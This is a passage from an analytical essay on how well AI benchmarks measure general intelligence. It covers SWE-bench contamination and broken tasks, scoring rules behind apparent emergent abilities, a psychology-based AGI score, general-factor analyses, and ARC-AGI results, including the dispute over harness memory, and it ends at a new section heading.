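Contamination pushed scores up instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible from the description alone. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, along with the software version that had introduced it. The auditors then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, over as many as 15 turns, to see what they had memorized. All three could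 reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem statements, sometimes word for word.

About 82 of the 138 audited problems were faulty, which is 16% of the full set of 500. If the other problems were sound, an honest programmer who solved every one of them would score about 84%. The 31 suspicious successes would add another 6 points. The best models were therefore so close to the limit that a lead of two or three points might reflect either better programming or better memory of the answers.

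OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 to be broken, and a separate review by human engineers judged 249 to be. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

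The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of tasks were broken, the best model must have passed some of them, since only 70% were sound. It could do so because some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution would pass. But the faults can't account for the whole rise. Even if the early model passed no broken tasks and the later one passed all of them, the later model still passed sound tasks equal to about 50% of the full set, compared with 23% for the early model. Unless contamination explains the rest of the rise, the progress was real, though its size is uncertain.

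OpenAI sells coding models, so it has a reason to blame failures on the questions. But it also exposed contamination in its own model, which made its results look worse, and outsiders share some of its doubts. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the older test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The audits most clearly undermine the common habit of treating a benchmark's last 20% as a measure of how much models still have to improve.

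### What 445 benchmarks measure

SWE-bench is unusual mainly in how carefully people have checked it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks presented at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to assess whether each benchmark supported the claims its creators based on it.

Of the benchmarks that came with a definition of what they measured, almost half measured something with no agreed definition. "Reasoning" was the most common subject. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38% reused questions from human exams or other existing sources. Only 53% came with any argument or evidence that they measured the right thing.

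Questions reused from human exams can mislead even without contamination. Contestants in the AIME mathematics competition cannot use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A high AIME score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle the awkward numbers that come up in ordinary calculations.

Bean and colleagues also found that only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. If two models score 80% and 82% on 500 questions, treated as a random sample, the standard error is about 1.8 points for each score and about 2.5 points for the difference. The model with the lower score could easily be the better one.

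Bean and colleagues' main example is GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren that its creators presented as a test of informal reasoning. To solve one, a model must read the story, decide which calculations to do, and do them correctly, and a wrong answer may come from a failure at any of these steps. Models did much worse when other researchers wrote new, similar problems, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues still judged GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, and objected only to using its results to make claims about logical reasoning.

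The review has weaknesses too. When two experts examined the same benchmark, they agreed only moderately well, and the sample left out tests that companies had published without peer review, many of which appear in announcements of new models. But the GSM8K example is still useful for reading claims about general intelligence, because it illustrates why a claim further from the task tested needs more evidence for the steps in between.

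### Sudden jumps in ability

The scoring rule can mislead too. Bean and colleagues report that 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which gives full credit to an answer that matches the official one and none to any other. This rule is central to a dispute about whether LLMs acquire new abilities suddenly.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it but smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They plotted scores on tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic against training computation. On many of these tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, after which scores rose steeply. Some people read this as a sign of general intelligence, because developers had not built in these abilities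 and the models seemed to have developed them on their own.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often came from the scoring rule. Suppose a problem takes L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and errors on different steps are independent. The chance of getting every step right is then p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. Here is what happens with five steps:

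| Accuracy on each step | Whole problem correct |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 59% |

The accuracy on each step rises evenly, but the score barely moves at first and then shoots up, so on a graph it would look as if the model had suddenly learned to solve the problem. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic answers to give partial credit for correct digits, the jump became a gradual improvement. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had claimed to see it, by choosing harsh scoring rules.

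Their argument removes one reason for believing that something qualitatively new appears at a certain model size, but it doesn't show that the final ability is an illusion. A program with one fatal error doesn't run, so a customer who wants a working program cares about the 3% and the 59%, even if the rise between them is smooth. The effect also grows with the length of the task. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 37% of 100-step tasks, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make a model abruptly more useful without any new kind of thinking.

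Partial credit can also hide a real change. For 47 × 68 = 3,196, a model can get the final 6 from 7 × 8 = 56 and the initial 3 by rounding the problem to 50 × 70 = 3,500. It then has half the digits right without having carried out the full multiplication. If a larger model learns the whole method, its partial-credit score will rise from 50% to 100%, which may look like improvement at the same method. Neither scoring rule can show whether the method changed.

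### An AGI score based on human psychology

Most benchmarks test one kind of task, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of generality. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to cover the whole range of tasks. They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scored such a system at 100%. The paper has 33 authors with very different views of current AI. They include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Marcus, who had dismissed the "sparks" paper.

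To decide what to test, Hendrycks and colleagues used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on others, the theory groups those tests under a memory ability. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues began with 16 broad abilities, dropped six physical or sensory ones, and defined ten machine abilities from the rest. Each of the ten counts for 10% of the total score.

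| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
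| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The total rose by 30 points in two years. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, which the scored version of GPT-4 could not do at all. Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Neither model could store new memories, so that ability added nothing. By this measure, progress was rapid but mostly in areas where developers already had a working method.

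Bubeck had judged GPT-4's theory of mind comparable to an adult's, based on puzzles such as the one about the cat. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no credit for theory of mind. They treat success on one set of examples as necessary but not sufficient for having an ability, so a few well-chosen stories would not have met their standard.

Their definition is a list of tasks, and they invite anyone to test a system and issue a score. This makes it hard for a developer to train a model for one fixed set of questions, but two careful graders may reach different totals. The score is also capped at the level of a well-educated adult, so a model that can prove new theorems gets the same 10% for mathematics as one that has mastered calculus.

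The scores describe models from 2023 and 2025. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still took its ability scores for a frontier model from this table in 2026. The method is not out of date, but the scores no longer describe the best current systems.

#### Adding up ten abilities

The most awkward step is combining the ten scores into one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean. Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81, which would make the system seem close to AGI. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it 0.

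These two averages reflect different theories of intelligence. An arithmetic mean lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, so excellent mathematics can offset an inability to store memories. A geometric mean treats every ability as indispensable, but it is very sensitive to small changes near zero. If the tenth score rises from 0 to 1 out of 100, the geometric mean rises from 0 to 57. It would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0, because neither could store memories, and so would not reflect any of the progress between them.

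Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues against equal weights using the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories. Its speed score adds 9 points toward AGI, but he doubts that a system should be called generally intelligent if it can retain nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves raise almost the same problem, warning that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

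However, some people with severe amnesia do well on ordinary intelligence tests, and few would say that they have no general intelligence, even though they can no longer live and work independently. So a zero for memory is strong evidence that GPT-5 could not replace a well-educated adult, but weaker evidence that it lacked general intelligence in every sense.

Developers can also hide a gap in a model's abilities with a workaround. A model with no lasting memory can reread a project's entire code at the start of each session, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality, because rereading becomes impractical when a task depends on weeks of experience. That is an engineering claim and could turn out to be wrong. People also write things down, and if notes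 and search served a machine as well as memory serves a person, it would be odd to deny the machine credit because the information was stored outside it.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, finds one clear strength in this approach. Psychologists fixed the list of abilities before the argument about LLMs began, so nobody can shorten it to suit a particular model. But the paper also points out that covering many areas differs from coping with new conditions. A model could in principle learn each of the ten areas from separate data and reach a high total without being able to handle an eleventh. This problem doesn't arise in the human theory, because people who do well in one area tend to do well in others.

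### One factor behind many tests

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. This is one of the oldest findings in psychology. Psychologists summarise it with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between the scores. Finding one requires scores from many test-takers, so researchers could not have found one from GPT-4's results alone. They have since looked for a general factor across many models.

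One common method is principal component analysis, which combines the test scores into a weighted sum, with the weights chosen so that the sum varies as much as possible from one model to the next. Suppose three tests are each rescaled to have a variance of 1, so that the total variance is 3. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are equal, and the resulting component has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. It therefore accounts for 2.6 / 3, or 87%, of the total, so replacing the three scores with this single number would still rank the models fairly well.

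Real benchmarks give similar figures. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) explains that there had previously been too few capable models for this sort of analysis. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, identified a general factor in LLMs' test scores and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. Larger models scored higher on both, though each further increase in size helped less.

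*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Its first component accounted for 90% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks with a different method and also found evidence of a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

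*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports an exception, a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge. But some of the correlations in that analysis are based on as few as five models, so this one may be due to chance.

#### What the factor might be

The statistics don't establish that better models have more general intelligence. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, height, vocabulary and arithmetic skill are all correlated, and a first component would capture much of the variation in all three, but it would mostly measure age.

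For language models, the obvious counterpart of age is training compute, the amount of calculation that went into building the model. Suppose that each of the three tests above has a correlation of 0.9 with training compute. The partial correlation between two tests, which removes the part that compute can explain, is:

(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = −0.01 / 0.19 ≈ −0.05

The general factor almost disappears after controlling for training compute. Companies that spend more on training may simply buy more mathematics data, code and science texts, which would improve separate skills together without any common ability.

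The calculation doesn't refute the idea of a common ability either. More compute might improve a general ability, which in turn raises every score. Removing the effect of compute would then also remove the effect of the ability, and the partial correlation would again be close to zero. Both explanations fit the same scores. To separate them, researchers would have to intervene, for example by giving a model extra training only in mathematics and checking whether it also improves at unrelated tasks. Bubeck's experiment with equations and Wikipedia was a small step in that direction.

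The sample is also a problem. Many of the 156 models share a developer and much of their training data with others on the list, so treating them as independent cases is rather like studying human intelligence in a few large families.

The tests may also be too alike. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), tests of mathematics, for example, should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less well with tests of something else (discriminant validity). If all tests correlate strongly, they show convergent validity but little discriminant validity. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets the single factor it found as strong evidence of a general capability, and also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

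A general factor also can't show that every model lacks a particular ability. If all 156 models scored zero on a test of lasting memory, the scores would have no variance, so the test would drop out of the analysis and the general factor would look as strong as before. A population of models can therefore have a strong general factor even though each of them scores 0% on one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities.

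#### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to put models on one scale. Developers rarely test their models on the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy, so scores from 2023 and 2026 are hard to compare directly. Epoch deals with this by borrowing a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is:

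score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the published results. For example, using invented numbers, a model with a capability of 140 would score 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and a model with a capability of 150 would score 73%. A model tested only on new, hard benchmarks can be placed on the same scale as one tested only on old benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on some of each.

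The formula gives each model a single capability value. If a model is excellent at programming and poor at science, the formula counts the difference as error around an average. The index therefore assumes a general factor, and a smooth rise in the index isn't separate evidence that such a factor exists. Whatever their cause, the correlations described above make the assumption reasonable for summarising benchmarks.

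Broken questions also distort the scale. If 16% of a benchmark's problems are impossible, a flawless programmer would score 84%. With the same invented slope of 0.1, the formula would place that programmer only about 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty, no matter how much better the programmer was. Harder benchmarks can correct the error if their own questions are sound.

The title of Ilić and Gignac's paper raises the remaining problem of whether the pattern indicates general intelligence or achievement, which is psychologists' term for what someone has already learned. A student who has taken more courses will do better at history, chemistry and French, but may not be quicker to learn Japanese. The benchmarks in these studies mostly cover programming and school and university subjects, for which the internet has enormous amounts of study material. One would expect much the same general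 factor from these benchmarks whether models differed in intelligence or only in how much of this material they had learned.

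## ARC-AGI: puzzles designed so that stored knowledge does not help

A test can separate intelligence from achievement only if studying for it helps very little. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles that he hoped would meet this condition. LLMs did badly on it for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, has since released two more versions. OpenAI relied on a near-perfect score on the third when it declared an "AGI era" in September 2026.

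### Why Chollet discounts skill bought with data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the puzzles, Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two people who have never seen chess reach the same standard, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition, at least at chess. A fair comparison has to allow for what each learner knew at the start, how much practice each has had, and how far the test tasks differ from the ones they practised.

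Chollet discounted skill that comes from huge amounts of data because the data can substitute for the ability to learn, which he wanted to measure. A program that stores the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers, all 8,100 of them, never gets one wrong, but it can't add 100 and 1. Extending the table would let the program answer more sums without making it any better at learning. An LLM is far more than a lookup table, but its exam scores leave a similar doubt about how well it can learn.

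Chollet thought that intelligence only makes sense relative to a stated range of tasks, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula covers every environment a computer could simulate. He also thought that researchers should compare general AI with humans, with both starting from similar basic knowledge. His puzzles therefore rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that a closed shape has an inside and an outside.

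Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one public puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background. The second is the same, except that black cells completely enclosed by green have turned yellow. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with the right colour in every cell. The next puzzle has a different rule, so memorising this one is little help.

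### How models caught up with the first two versions

The best of 913 teams in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles, using a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs became much larger over the next few years but did not master the test. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

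Reasoning models changed this. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. OpenAI told ARC Prize that this version's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. That isn't the same as seeing the answers, because the scored puzzles were private, but it was still practice, which Chollet's definition counts against a system.

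ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made each puzzle depend on several steps or interacting rules. At launch, Claude 3.7 scored 0.0% at 12 cents per puzzle, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3% at less than half a cent, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) also verified a system from the company Poetiq that repeatedly tested and revised Gemini 3 Pro's answers. The system raised Gemini's score from 31% to 54%, but increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $30.

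The human average usually cited for ARC-AGI-2 is 60%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that it is unclear which puzzles this average covers, so nobody can say exactly when models overtook people. GPT-5.2 came close to the 60% average, scoring 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. Human participants were paid $5 for each puzzle they solved, plus an attendance fee.

The last row of the table gives scores for a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, on all three versions. The scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

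| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Grids | Grids with several rules at once | Games without instructions |
| Meant to resist | Memorised answers | Shallow reasoning | Practice on similar puzzles; blind search |
| Human reference | About 30 seconds per puzzle | About 300 seconds per puzzle; 60% average score | At least two players finished each game |
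| Early AI scores | About 20% (2020) | 0% to 3% (spring 2025) | 0.1% to 0.5% (March 2026) |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |

ARC Prize doubts that better reasoning explains all of the rise in scores on the first two versions. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code, yet the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta in its reasoning. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions by computer and train on the successful ones, until new private puzzles closely resemble those used in training. ARC Prize admitted that it didn't know how much this had helped, or whether anyone had done it on purpose.

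A good score doesn't require a general system either. One of the foundation's 2025 prizes went to a network with only 7 million parameters, which scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and can't hold a conversation. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. High scores from LLMs are therefore interesting mainly because LLMs can also do much else, and the scores are less interesting the more a developer has prepared the model for the puzzles.

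### A game about a bucket

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has up to five action keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell, but nobody explains what the controls do or what the goal is. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Only 25 are public, and the foundation made the private ones different and harder so that practising on the public games would help less. It also rejected levels that a player pressing keys at random could win more than once in 10,000 tries, though it was more lenient with the opening level.

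In one of the public games, code-named cd82, the player controls a bucket. One key turns it and another dips it in paint, and the goal is to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. A new player has to discover all of this by pressing keys and watching what changes. The game has six levels, and eight of the 11 people who tried it finished.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how both models failed at the benchmark. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key turned the bucket and another applied paint, but it never combined the two into a plan for copying the pattern. GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for other, familiar games, including one about falling sand. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves despite misinterpreting what clicking did, but the same mistake ruined its attempt at the second level. On the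 private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

### How the score works

The scoring rule rewards learning in few moves. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in its human baseline by the number the model used, then squares the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 25%. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count as actions. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, which makes 15 in total. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is:

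(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 7/15, or 47%

It could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%, on that game without finishing the last level, however efficiently it played. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Squaring makes the rule harsh. ARC Prize normally stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, and a model that finished every level just within that limit would score only 4%. momom2, a pseudonymous critic on the forum LessWrong, complained that the rule penalizes anything below human efficiency and comes close to a yes-or-no test of whether a model matches people. In practice, the rule seems to have distorted scores less than it could have. ARC Prize had expected models to waste actions, but found that the best ones generally played about as efficiently as people once they understood a game.

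The critic's objection to the human side of the comparison is stronger. ARC Prize advertised ARC-AGI-3 by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games, while AI scored below 1%. The human figure means that at least two of roughly ten people finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two of 14 players finished the game bp35. Typical players would therefore score well below 100%, even on the easier public set.

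Some players probably gave up too soon. They had 90 minutes for about nine games and earned $5 for each success, so it made sense to abandon a difficult game. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop.

The baseline comes only from people who completed the level. ARC Prize first used the second-best of them, then switched to the median in April 2026 because one lucky choice could give a player an unusually low count. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point. A model that matches this baseline plays as efficiently as the typical successful player, and so more efficiently than the typical player overall. ARC Prize's choice of baseline therefore exaggerated how far behind AI was in March, but it makes a high score in September more impressive.

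### Astra's two scores

Scores stayed below 2% until GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in the summer, 18 times the score of GPT-5.5. The commentator Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, found this both incredibly good and incredibly bad, given that the same model could work on open problems in mathematics. Opus 5 then scored 30.2% in July. On 3 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the semi-private games, one for each harness.

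With the Standard harness, the model decides what to write in its notes, and these notes are what it carries forward through the game. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and it condenses a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

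| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

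Astra, run in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It kept notes in a compact code of its own, recording the position of each object and the moves it planned to make. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed human efficiency by the benchmark's own measure.

Astra used few moves, but it cost far more than the human testers. If the run that scored 99.9% covered all 55 semi-private games, it cost about $342 per game. The human testers cost about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each success. Chollet's definition concerns how much experience a learner needs, so ARC Prize was right to count moves for that purpose. But Astra may have needed few moves because it did far more computation between them than a person could.

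#### Whose memory is it?

OpenAI had raised the question of harness memory before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, compared GPT-5.6 Sol's play in the official harness with its play in OpenAI's own. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and, according to the news site Noqta, deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded about 175,000 characters. No leading model had got past the first level of the bucket game on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six with the two memory settings switched on. Noqta reports that the change raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

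The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that 38.3% with the official scores of 7.8% for the same model and 30.2% for Opus 5. The comparison is misleading because the official scores come from harder, private games.

Chollet replied that a harness is unacceptable if someone made it for the benchmark or put knowledge of the games into it, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment that supports his distinction. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The 97.1% partly reflects the intelligence of the researchers, who had worked out a strategy that happened to suit that game.

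The Provider Adapter doesn't give the model a strategy for any game. It mostly keeps the model from losing its train of thought, and no one made the human players lose theirs. Astra's results also suggest that lost information caused many of its failures in the Standard harness. With the adapter, Astra's score hardly depended on how much it reasoned, but in the Standard harness it scored about half as well with a low level of reasoning as with none. That drop is hard to explain unless Astra's main difficulty was retaining the results of its reasoning.

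The memory should therefore count as part of the system in comparisons with people. ARC Prize also has a sound reason for keeping the Standard harness, which gives models from different companies the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixed the two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, but believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra can't do reliably on these results.

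### Practice before the test

The scoring rule counts a model's experience inside a game, but not the games it played during training. A model that has practised on a million generated puzzle games may need very few moves to understand another one. By Chollet's definition, it would then be less intelligent than its score implies. Many of the human testers will have played video games too, but not on that scale.

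Direct evidence of such practice is scarce. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and has not explained the model's large gain. The Decoder compared that gain with results on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and roughly tied with two other models, one also from Anthropic. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

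Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the same kind, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. Stating a game's rules before the first move is certainly a sign of familiarity rather than exploration. One person's private test is weak evidence about Opus 5, and weaker still about Astra, a different company's model. But OpenAI had also studied the benchmark closely by July. Because the private games differ from the public ones, memorised solutions can't easily explain a score of 99.9% on them. General practice with puzzle games could explain much more of it. The best check would be a new set of games with unusual combinations of rules, written after Astra was finished and played by both Astra and new human testers.

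### Beyond the grid

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. A new employee, by contrast, has to deal with colleagues who change their minds, conflicting instructions and tasks with no clear end. The games also don't require a player to remember anything the next day, so the office system that forgets every conversation could in principle get a perfect score.

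*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the earlier grids also represent a very specific kind of problem, in which the solver looks for the simplest rule and there is only one correct answer. It adds that Chollet's list of core knowledge omits logical operations, such as AND and NOT, that some puzzles use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a definition tied so closely to one type of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that type. ARC-AGI-3 is a broader test because it added exploration and the discovery of goals, but it still uses abstract puzzles on a coloured grid.

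These omissions weaken the evidence from success more than the evidence from failure. In March, the game results were strong evidence that leading models could not learn a simple unfamiliar system by trying things out, at least in the official harness. By September, they were strong evidence that one model could, in a small, predictable world. The inability to learn this way had been a central part of the case against seeing LLMs as early general intelligence.

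### Chollet's verdict, before and after

Chollet has kept much the same definition since 2019, but his view of the technology has changed considerably. His foundation holds that LLMs without extra reasoning during a task can only recall and blend patterns from their training data. It credits o1 and o3 with the first signs of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. When o3 did well in December 2024, Chollet called ARC-AGI a critical benchmark for detecting such breakthroughs, but "not an acid test for AGI". He said AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI.

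A year later, ARC Prize still considered machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and "paradigm-shifting innovation" to be science fiction. *ARC-AGI-3*, a paper Chollet co-wrote, later described such machines as only "well outside our reach". It also argued that models' reasoning, unlike human reasoning, remained tied to what they had learned about a subject. After Astra, an ARC Prize report that Chollet reviewed before publication described a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation. ARC Prize also repeated its position from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Chollet's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that they lacked the evidence to call it AGI yet.

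Chollet's criterion predates Astra's result by almost two years, so it would be unfair to accuse him of inventing this reservation to deny Astra its success. Under that criterion, however, no single score can settle the matter, because people must repeatedly try and fail to design tasks that are easy for humans but hard for models.

ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Case and Danger already give open-ended innovation as the subject of ARC-AGI-4. Neither kind of test would be easy for regular humans, so a model might fail one and still meet Chollet's criterion, if nobody can find a task that is easy for regular humans and that the model fails.

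## Experiments that alter familiar problems

ARC-AGI tests models on puzzles they have never seen. Other researchers take a task that a model already does well and change one condition. For example, someone who adds by carrying can also add in base 9 once told to carry at nine instead of ten, but someone who has memorised the answers can't. If the same method still works after the change but the model's score falls sharply, the original score must have depended on something besides the method.

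Before drawing that conclusion, researchers have to check that the change doesn't make the problem inherently harder and that the model understood the change. A score that stays high is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the altered version may be in the training data too.

### Sums in base 9 and upside-down unicorns

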